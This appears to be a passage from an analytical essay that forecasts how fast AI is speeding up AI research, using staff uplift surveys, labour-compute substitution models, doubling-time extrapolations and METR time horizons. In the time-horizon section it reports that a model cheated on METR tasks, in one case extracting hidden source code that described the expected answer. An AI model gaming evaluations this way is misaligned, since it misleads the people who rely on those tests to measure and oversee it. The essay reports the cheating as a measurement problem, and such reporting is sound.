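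One third may be too low for this purpose. Budget shares show what a company gains by hiring more people, but uplift measures how much faster the existing people work. Four times as many researchers would achieve less than the same researchers working four times as fast, because they would duplicate each other's work and need more coordination. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, uses a weight of 0.55 for working speed and gives 0.3 to 0.7 as a somewhat plausible range. At 0.55, a 4x uplift makes research 2.1 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of only 3.5x. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, a 4x uplift makes research 1.5 to 2.6 times as fast.

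The budget shares are also becoming outdated. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is in effect spending on labour, though it appears in the accounts as compute.

Faster research speeds up only part of AI progress, because some progress comes from larger training runs, which AI assistance does not directly speed up. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms, so research at 2.1 times the old pace makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.1 + ⅓). Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* attributes half to software, which would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. With a labour weight of one third, the same 4x uplift makes overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times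 as fast.

Anthropic's conversion is more conservative than any of these. It said that doubling its overall progress would require roughly ten times the 4x uplift it observed, or about 40x. Redwood Research thinks about 5x would be enough, and understands that the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8x. In Redwood Research's formula, Anthropic's claim implies a labour weight of about a quarter. Anthropic has not published its method, so it may believe that labour matters very little, or it may not believe that 4x measures how much faster its staff really work. Redwood Research guessed that they work about 1.55 times as fast, which by its formula makes overall progress just under 1.2 times as fast.

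### Can labour replace experiments?

These calculations again fix σ at 1, this time between labour and the compute a company uses for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it instead. They gathered headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If the two replace each other easily, companies should have responded by using much more compute per researcher, and the size of the response gives σ.

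They estimated σ at 2.58 when they used the quantity of compute as the input, which implies that labour can readily substitute for compute. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, as in Amdahl's law, extra researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

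Both estimates reflect a fall in wages' share of research spending. Compute became cheaper relative to wages, so when the other input is measured as compute, companies spent a growing share on the input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when one thing can replace another. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. When the input is measured in experiments of that size, companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, as they would if they could not do without it.

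We can't tell from the data which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio had stayed constant, its exact value wouldn't matter. But a constant ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

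The higher estimate isn't robust either. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1. They don't choose between the two measures, and conclude that much depends on whether progress needs experiments at the scale of the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

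For small uplifts, this uncertainty has a limited effect. The table below assumes a labour weight of one third and a fixed supply of compute. It uses the CES formula for fixed quantities because a company cannot turn spare staff time into chips, whereas a researcher can turn coding time into thinking time. The formula is [⅓*L*^ρ + ⅔]^(1/ρ), where *L* is the factor by which labour increases and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

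| σ between labour and compute | Pace of research with 4 times the labour | Pace of research with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.33x | 1.49x |
| 1 | 1.59x | 4.6x |
| 2.58 | 1.83x | 20x |

Assuming Cobb-Douglas introduces little error in forecasting a 4x uplift, unless σ is very close to zero. But if AI supplies a hundred times the present labour, the forecast depends mostly on the choice of σ.

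Better evidence could come from experiments or surveys. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### Will compute hold research back?

The basic argument that limited computing power will hold back the speedup is that researchers usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method works, so they have to try it. Once every chip is busy, adding researchers only makes the queue longer. The remaining ideas also get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments than the last.

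Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out a numerical version of the bottleneck argument, which it then disputes. One study of American manufacturing estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7. If the same value held for AI research, and labour and compute had equal weight, research on today's chips could never go more than about six times as fast, no matter how many AI researchers a company ran or how clever they were. Other economic estimates of σ imply ceilings between 2x and 100x.

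Forethought doubts that factories are a good guide, because AI researchers can save compute in ways that have no real equivalent on a production line. They can test ideas on smaller models, design experiments better, and stop a run as soon as it looks hopeless. Experiments also need less compute as algorithms become more efficient, so a company that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can run twice as many at the same level of capability.

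An invented example shows how these savings multiply. A company has enough compute for 100 experiments a month. Bugs ruin 20 of them, and one in ten of the rest leads to an improvement, so the company finds eight improvements a month. If AI helps its staff design experiments that need a third less compute, the company can run 150 a month. If AI also helps them halve the share that bugs ruin, 135 of those experiments are usable and lead to 13.5 improvements, almost 1.7 times as many as before on the same chips. Current models can help with bugs. Claude, for example, traced the fault that was crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs.

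Relying on smaller experiments is the weak point. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that his team at the University of Chicago's XLab found that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. If so, a company that tested only on small models would miss the improvements it most wanted.

Forethought replies that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so that fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. This is a good point, but not a decisive one, because the number of researchers grew a great deal over the same decade and may have hidden the effect of having fewer large experiments.

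Forethought's best guess is that the ceiling is above about 30x. If so, compute would barely limit research speed at the uplifts forecasters now discuss. With equal weights and a ceiling of about 30x, ten times the labour makes research 2.8 times as fast, compared with 3.2 times under Cobb-Douglas. Kwa also notes that the supply of compute is currently tripling every year. At a compute weight of 0.45, this multiplies research input by about 1.6 each year, even without help from AI.

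### Research taste

In the invented example, one experiment in ten led to an improvement. Researchers call the skill of choosing the right experiments "research taste". If AI improved this skill enough to raise the success rate to 15%, the company would find about 20 improvements a month instead of 13.5, without more chips, code or working hours. Unlike the other gains, better taste makes each experiment more valuable.

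Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* is right that a company with more good ideas than it can test gains little from another source of equally good ones. But it goes too far in claiming that a company short of compute should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's. Such an AI could still debug other people's experiments and make them smaller.

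Better research taste might speed up progress a great deal. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would go if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. According to Forethought, the median guess was six times. If labour has a weight of one third, the company would need 216 times as much labour of the existing quality to get the same effect. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and being a better researcher involves more than taste, but even a much smaller effect could outweigh a large gain in coding speed.

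So far, AI seems to have contributed little research judgement. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes the acceleration as concentrated in engineering work instead. When Anthropic compared its models with researchers who had chosen their next step well, the models did better only about a fifth of the time. For now, it therefore makes sense to treat uplift as more labour of the same kind.

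That could change as models improve, and the conversion from uplift to research speedup would change with it. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency lets the same chips supply more AI labour, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. If tasks cannot replace each other, the human-only tasks soon limit how much extra AI labour can speed up research. By Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup is 2x when those tasks take up half the work and 10x when they take up a tenth. A forecaster who measured the conversion while humans still made most of the decisions would then underestimate how much later models speed up research.

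## Extrapolating the speedup to a date

Forecasting when an automated coder will arrive requires only the present coding uplift, its growth rate, and the level of uplift at which an automated coder would exist. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a model with just these three inputs as a simpler companion to its full model.

### The formula

Let *U*₀ be coding uplift today, *D* the doubling time of uplift minus one, and *U*\* the uplift at the automated coder. AI's contribution is now *U*₀ − 1 and doubles every *D* months, so after *t* months it is (*U*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*D*). The automated coder arrives when this equals *U*\* − 1. Solving for *t* gives

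*t* = *D* × log₂[(*U*\* − 1)/(*U*₀ − 1)]

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come, and *D* is how long each one takes.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2x for uplift today, five months for the doubling time and 20x for the automated coder. AI's contribution must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that is May 2028. Like all the group's forecasts, this one assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. (Calculations with no named source, here and below, are the author's own.)

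Kokotajlo arrived at the 2x by weighing Anthropic's 4x poll result against lower estimates, including a private estimate of 1.7x from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt's figure covers all the labour in AI research, and uplift in coding alone is presumably higher. For the 20x, the group started with the full model's median of 32x and lowered it because the model leaves out the possibility of using AIs for coding tasks that they do less efficiently than people.

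If AI gives a company a 20x uplift, the company would produce a twentieth of its present output without it. It would rather lose its programmers than its AIs only if the AIs, working alone, could produce more than that twentieth. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's update, a reader objected that AIs that produce nothing without a programmer will fail this test at any uplift. The reply was that AIs are taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair proxy for how close they are to doing all of it.

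The direction seems right, but that doesn't tell us where the threshold is. As another comment pointed out, managers might turn to AI instead of employees well before 32x, or the best programmers might go far beyond 32x before any manager makes that switch.

### Why the model subtracts one

If uplift minus one grows exponentially, it approaches zero as we trace it back in time, so early AI tools would have had almost no effect on programmers' output. Exponential growth in uplift itself would instead imply that early tools reduced output, and by more the further back we went. For example, if uplift doubled every ten months to reach 2x in August 2026, it would have been 1x in October 2025 and 0.5x in December 2024, which would mean AI was then halving programmers' output.

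The formula still can't describe tools that slow people down. In METR's first trial, uplift was about 0.84x, which makes AI's contribution negative. Repeatedly doubling a negative number never produces 19, so the exponential can only start once the tools help.

The forecast date also depends on which quantity is extrapolated. At an uplift of 2x, AI contributes half the output. If that half is doubling every five months, total output is growing at a rate that would double it in ten. At that rate, going from 2x to 20x takes 3.3 doublings of ten months each, or 33 months, whereas extrapolating AI's contribution gives 21 months. The two forecasters agree about today's uplift and how fast it is rising, but disagree about how growth will change as the human share of output shrinks.

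### What moves the date

The table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

| Input changed | Months to automated coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift at automated coder 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The doubling time, *D*, matters most because the wait is proportional to it. Doubling *D* doubles the wait to 42 months. The other two inputs are inside the logarithm, so doubling AI's present contribution, or halving the contribution required, shortens the wait by only one doubling time, or five months.

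The largest shift in the table nevertheless comes from an uplift of 1.04x. This is the lower of the two results from METR's second trial. METR thinks both are too low, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound. The shift is so large because a contribution of 0.04 is nearly five doublings short of 1. Near 1x, a small difference in uplift is a large proportional difference in contribution. Forecasters quote both 1.04x and 1.2x from that trial, and the two are hard to tell apart statistically, but 1.04x implies an automated coder in 44 months and 1.2x implies one in 33.

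Better measurements of present uplift would largely remove this problem. The wait is 26 months at Redwood Research's published guess of 1.55x and 13 months at 4x. Those estimates differ greatly on how useful AI was to Anthropic's staff in the spring of 2026, but they move the date by only about a year. Disagreement about the doubling time can easily move it by more.

### Estimating the doubling time

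The AI Futures Project starts from Anthropic's staff surveys, which it says show coding uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. AI's contribution, measured as the uplift above 1x, therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months.

According to a footnote to the update, the 1.25x is the median for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among 30 people chosen because they used Claude Code the most. The 4x for Mythos Preview is a geometric mean over a wider group. Heavy users probably gain more than their colleagues, so a comparable figure for 2025 might have been lower than 1.25x and the growth even faster. But Anthropic's larger survey of August 2025 gave 1.5x, and with that as the first point, the doubling time is 2.7 months.

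Averages differ as well. wunan, a forum contributor, drew attention to an Anthropic system card in which power users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. In terms of AI's contribution, that is the difference between 1 and more than 2. A forecaster who takes the median from one survey and the ordinary mean from the next could therefore add a whole doubling that never happened. (A geometric mean is less exposed to this, since a few enormous answers pull it up less.)

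Neither correction is the one that the AI Futures Project makes. Its concern is that Mythos Preview was an unusually large step.

### A release ahead of its trend

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. Its models' scores rose along a nearly straight line until Mythos Preview, which scored well above it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, estimates from Anthropic's graph that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview about 161 in April. An eight-point gain had previously taken about six months.

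If uplift depends on capability, part of the rise to 4x came from this jump. To correct for the jump, the AI Futures Project replaced Mythos Preview's real date with the date it would have appeared on the long-term trend. The 3.6 doublings then take about twelve and a half months instead of seven, which gives a corrected doubling time of about 3.5 months.

The correction in effect treats Mythos Preview as five or six months early. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* provides estimates for a rough check. If Opus 4.6 was on trend and the next two months brought six months of progress, Mythos Preview was four months early, and the corrected doubling time is 3.1 months. The article also derives a larger jump, worth 8.6 months of progress, from a slope that Anthropic published. That makes the model 6.6 months early and the doubling time 3.8 months. The corrected figure of 3.5 months lies between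 these two results, so it is sensible if the correction itself is.

The corrected figure is the better guide to the future if the jump in capability came from one unusually large model and isn't repeated. If the jump was the beginning of a faster trend, the correction removes the growth that the forecaster wants to measure. In April nobody could tell which was the case. Anthropic estimated that growth was 1.86 times as fast as before if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6.

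Kokotajlo then lengthened the doubling time from 3.5 months to five, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose impression is that uplift doubles more slowly. No measurement supports this adjustment, which moves the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 15 months away to 21. The adjustment is still reasonable, because the trend rests on two surveys.

### Bias in the level and bias in the growth

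The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the bias has been "significantly increasing over time". That is true if staff overstate AI's contribution by a constant proportion, but not if they overstate their whole uplift by a constant proportion.

If staff always report 1.2 times their real uplift, dividing both survey values by 1.2 gives 1.04x and 3.33x. AI's contribution then rose from about 0.04 to 2.33, a factor of 56 or 5.8 doublings, and the doubling time falls to about 1.2 months. If staff report 1.25 times their real uplift, the first uplift is exactly 1x, so AI's contribution starts at zero and no doubling time exists. Correcting for this kind of bias therefore doesn't support a later date.

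It is harder to rule out a bias that has grown. According to Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that AI sped up research engineering at Anthropic by about 1.75x in the spring of 2026, and he thinks that reasonably informed employees who have considered the question in some detail would put the overall gain closer to 1.5x than 4x. If 1.75x is right, the poll exaggerated AI's contribution fourfold, reporting 3 when it was 0.75. What follows for growth depends on the earlier survey:

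- If staff also exaggerated fourfold in September 2025, real uplift was then only 1.06x, and the doubling time is still two months.
- If they were accurate in September, the contribution tripled from 0.25 to 0.75, and the doubling time is 4.4 months.

Nobody measured the bias in September 2025, so we can't tell from the surveys which is closer. METR (2026) reviewed the model-use survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticised the sample size, the granularity of the questions and the framing. If any of these changed from one survey to the next, the bias could change too.

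If estimates exaggerate AI's contribution by a constant factor, the actual date will still be later than the forecast, because the estimates overstate the starting level. A fourfold exaggeration means that two more doublings are needed, which would take ten months at Kokotajlo's pace.

### The poll of October 2026

A later estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports from the assessment that employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as without AI. That is double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

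Starting from 4x in March, each doubling time implies a different result for that poll. Another twelvefold rise in AI's contribution over the next seven months would have taken uplift to 37x. The corrected doubling time of 3.5 months implies 13x, and Kokotajlo's five months implies about 9x. The reported 12x is close to the corrected figure and, taken literally, gives a doubling time of 3.7 months.

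The result, however, counts against the reasoning behind the correction. On the old trend, Anthropic would not have reached Mythos Preview's capability level until around October. If its models had fallen back to that trend, staff should have kept reporting about 4x. They reported three times that, so Mythos Preview looks more like the start of a higher trend than a temporary lead.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person isn't a gain in the speed of the whole company. Infobae also describes the answers as going *up to* 12x, which would be a weaker result than an average of 12x. If 12x is an ordinary mean, it isn't comparable with the geometric mean in March. If the typical answer were 8x, the doubling time since March would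 be 5.7 months.

The *level* of uplift that staff report clearly doesn't belong in the formula, because the 20x threshold refers to real uplift, and self-reported uplift is on a different scale. Starting from the reported 12x, 20x is less than one doubling away, so at five months per doubling the automated coder would arrive four months after the poll, in February 2027. Yet the people METR interviewed said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting, with little fully autonomous work so far.

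The next table collects the estimates of *D* and shows how long each would take to bring uplift from 2x to 20x.

| Evidence | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Months from 2x to 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, 1.25x to 4x in seven months | 2.0 months | 8 |
| The same, both values divided by 1.2 | 1.2 months | 5 |
| The same, corrected for Mythos Preview | 3.5 months | 15 |
| Anthropic staff, 1.5x to 4x (August 2025 to March 2026) | 2.7 months | 12 |
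| Anthropic staff, 4x to 12x (March to October 2026) | 3.7 months | 16 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | 21 |
| METR's survey, 1.3x to 2x (March 2025 to March 2026) | 6.9 months | 29 |
| METR's survey, 2x to an expected 2.5x (to March 2027) | 20.5 months | 87 |

The respondents to METR's survey mostly worked outside Anthropic and estimated the value of all their work, so their uplift may really have grown more slowly than coding uplift at Anthropic. Their forecast of 2.5x deserves little weight because it implies a sharp slowdown for which nobody has offered a reason. Without it, the range is still about 5 to 29 months. Five months per doubling seems a defensible compromise, though the October poll is some evidence for a shorter time.

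### Extrapolating the share of work that AI leads

Forecasters can also extrapolate Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. An exponential can fit this growth only briefly, because a share can't exceed 100%. The usual alternative is to fit a straight line to the share's log-odds.

The odds of a share are the share divided by the remainder, so they are 1 to 99 at 1% and 26 to 74 at 26%. If the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, rises in a straight line, the odds grow by a constant factor each month. The share then follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near 0%, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near 100%. If we take the February value as 1%, the odds grew about 35-fold in six months, or 1.8-fold per month. At that rate, the share would go from 26% to 50% in 1.8 months, as the odds grow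 2.8-fold to 1, and would reach 90% 5.5 months after the 26% reading, when the odds have grown almost 26-fold to 9.

A linear extrapolation of the share itself rises 4.2 percentage points a month. It reaches 50% after 5.8 months and 90% after 15 months, and passes 100% after 18 months.

| Month | Straight line in log-odds | Straight line in the share |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 26% | 26% |
| November 2026 | 67% | 39% |
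| February 2027 | 92% | 51% |
| August 2027 | 99.8% | 76% |

The log-odds forecast is sensitive to the first value, which Anthropic gave only as "under 1%". If it was really 0.1% rather than 1%, the odds started ten times lower and grew much faster, so the line reaches 50% in 1.1 months and 90% in 3.3. The straight-line forecast of the share hardly changes. With log-odds, the date when Claude is forecast to lead 90% of the work can depend on whether it led one task in a hundred or one in a thousand last winter, and no rating by another Claude can reliably establish which.

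Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead research by mid-2027 and that research would plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. His dates are much closer to a straight-line extrapolation of the share, which gives 68% in June 2027 and 93% in December.

Anthropic seems not to have published a later value of the index by early November 2026, so neither line has been tested. A test may come soon, since Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company would share its analysis of its speed of progress "in the coming weeks". A November value near 67% or near 39% would strongly favor one line over the other. Other companies' figures won't help much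 until they measure the same thing. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic concedes no standard method exists.

Amdahl's law connects the index to the uplift model. If AI takes over a share *a* of the work and finishes it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before, the uplift is 1/(1 − *a*). Uplift minus one is then *a*/(1 − *a*), which is the odds for a share of *a*. On this assumption, exponential growth in AI's contribution and a straight line in log-odds are the same forecast. An uplift of 20x would require AI to take over 95% of the work, and taking over 26% would give only 1.35x.

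The odds in Anthropic's index doubled every five weeks, nearly twice as fast as even the steep rise from 1.25x to 4x in the staff surveys. The most likely explanation is that many tasks crossed the threshold for "leads" in the same few months.

### Three curves through the same points

Two measurements give a doubling time but can't test whether growth is exponential, because an exponential curve passes through any two positive, rising points, and so do many other curves. A third measurement can reveal a departure from exponential growth if the departure is larger than the measurement errors.

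Suppose uplift is 2x in August 2026, Kokotajlo's figure, and was 1.25x ten months earlier, as his five-month doubling time for AI's contribution implies. The table compares three curves through both points. One levels off at 10x, one is exponential, and in the third, each doubling of AI's contribution takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Months from August 2026 | Levels off at 10x | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
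|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.25x | 1.25x | 1.25x |
| −5 | 1.51x | 1.50x | 1.48x |
| 0 | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| 5 | 2.9x | 3x | 3.3x |
| 10 | 4.2x | 5x | 6.8x |
| 20 | 7.3x | 17x | 65x |
| Reaches 20x | Never | After 21 months | After 15 months |

To tell the curves apart, a survey halfway between the two points would have had to distinguish 1.48x from 1.51x, and no survey of uplift is nearly that precise. Even five months into the future, the curves differ by less than poll results usually differ from one another, and by the time the gap is clear, the forecast has mostly come true or failed.

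An S-curve far below its ceiling looks almost exactly like an exponential, as the first column shows, so the absence of flattening so far is weak evidence against an S-curve. Yet according to The Decoder, Anthropic considers it unlikely that its exponential trends will turn out to be S-curves, because it sees no flattening yet. The same article reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If reviewers can't go faster, uplift could level off even if the models keep improving.

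The AI Futures Project instead expects uplift to grow faster than exponentially. It chose the exponential as a reasonable default that roughly matches its past estimates, but in its full model the doubling time shrinks as the automated coder approaches. In that model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve with a ceiling above 100%, so the share reaches 100% at a finite level of capability. The group thinks a ceiling of exactly 100% would be unrealistic, because humans would then always be better at some important coding tasks. Under the Amdahl formula, uplift grows without limit as the share approaches 100%, so it must at some point grow faster than any exponential. An S-curve in the share of tasks can therefore produce exponential or faster growth in uplift, depending on the ceiling.

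Anthropic's code counts show how badly a short series can mislead. Kwa's simplest conversion estimates uplift as the square root of the increase in code per engineer. By this measure, uplift was 1.6x in the last quarter of 2025, then 2.4x and 2.8x in the next two quarters. The doubling time of AI's contribution lengthened from 2.3 months to 8 months. A forecaster in July 2026 could reasonably have concluded that growth was levelling off.

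The next figure reversed that. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the company's stock-market filing that code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. This converts to an uplift of 6.7x, with a doubling time of 1.8 months. The filing may count code differently from the earlier figures, and much of the extra code may be worth little. But such data usually has these problems, and the first three points gave no indication of the fourth.

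Even a short series can give an early hint that a trend has changed. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's original report on time horizons speculated, based on six data points, that the trend had been faster since 2024. The next update supported this.

When estimating how fast uplift doubles, the time between the first and last surveys matters more than the number of surveys. Suppose each survey could overstate or understate AI's contribution by a factor of up to 1.5. Errors in the first and last surveys would then add or remove at most 1.2 doublings, however far apart the surveys are. If a series shows the contribution doubling 3.6 times in seven months, the doubling time is between 1.5 and 2.9 months. Another seven months of growth at the same average rate would narrow the range to between 1.7 and 2.3 months. Ten more surveys in the same spring would not narrow it if enthusiasm biased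 their respondents' answers in the same way.

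## Capability trends and whether AI has made them steeper

If AI is speeding up research, capability scores should rise faster, so they offer a check on uplift estimates that doesn't depend on how productive people feel. The check is imprecise because scores are noisy and a steeper trend can have several causes, but a doubling of the pace that lasts a year should be visible. In November 2026, METR concluded that such a doubling was visible at Anthropic and that AI probably accounted for most of it, though the evidence for the steeper trend is better than the evidence for its cause.

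### From test results to a time horizon

METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. For most of its tasks METR pays professionals to do the same work, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model gets six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The curve has the form

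*p* = 1/[1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*]

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

METR first measured OpenAI's GPT-5 as having a 50% chance of success on 137-minute tasks and an 80% chance on 25-minute tasks, according to a forum post (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two values put *b* at about 0.8, and the curve then gives GPT-5 an 86% chance on a fifteen-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one. These are averages over very uneven results. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

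The professionals come to each task with little background, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what someone who already knew the project could do in that time.

### The choice of years

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line. In March 2025 this gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) repeated the exercise with more tasks and found doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

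A later starting year gives a faster trend but leaves fewer models to fit. Only 11 record-setting models have scores on the new suite. METR gave a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the period since 2024.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. On the old suite, the original GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes. On the new suite, their horizons are 3.5 and 320 minutes. The gap between the same two models therefore grew from 5.7 doublings to 6.5. Since they came out 32 months apart, the implied doubling time fell from 5.6 months to 4.9.

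Later estimates of the doubling time fall between the extremes. Poleg, who charts a newer version of METR's results, gives 188 days over the whole series and 129 days since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, gives four months.

The differences become large when forecasters extend the line. If the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, it would have to grow by a factor of 125, or just under seven doublings, to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

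| Doubling time | Months from 16 to 2,000 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | 20 | December 2027 |
| Four months (later readings) | 28 | August 2028 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 30 | October 2028 |
| Seven months (2019–2025) | 49 | May 2030 |

The longest window has the most data, but relying on it has already led at least one careful forecaster to underestimate progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that in January she estimated the old trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released a few weeks later, was already about 12 hours.

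### The top of the scale

Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them; the rest are estimates. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, the suite provides little evidence of where its success rate drops to 50%, so a few results can change the estimate a lot. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

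Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these estimates robust. The first two differ by about 4.6 doublings, which is about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

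In November 2026 METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A suite with longer tasks can again measure the most capable models on work with checkable answers, but much of the research that AI would have to take over doesn't have checkable answers.

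### Horizons on real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do inside companies. He claims that real-world time horizons are far shorter than benchmark ones and are also growing more slowly.

The claim that real horizons are shorter than METR's is fairly safe. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do worse when people judge the whole result. But if the real horizon is always a fifth of METR's, every forecast date slips by only 2.3 doublings, or about nine months if each doubling takes four months. How fast the gap is growing matters more, and the evidence on that conflicts. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), published in March 2026, Redwood Research estimated that horizons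 on internal company tasks were a half to a third of METR's and thought the gap wasn't growing rapidly, whereas Naam finds that it grows every month.

Naam relies partly on figures from OpenAI. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's through the midpoints of the two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is not slow.

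Naam, however, looks at the 80% horizon, which rises only from about 13 minutes to 16 on the same two curves. At that rate, it would take about a year and a half to double. The agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and raised the 50% horizon much more than the 80% horizon. The 80% values are very rough because they lie far outside the bands that OpenAI reported. Still, Naam could be right about reliable work while METR's trend holds for work that succeeds half the time. Which kind of work matters more for AI research depends on how easily a researcher can spot a failed attempt and run it again.

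OpenAI's averages also combine very different success rates. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. A change in the mix of tasks will change the measured horizon even if the agents stay the same.

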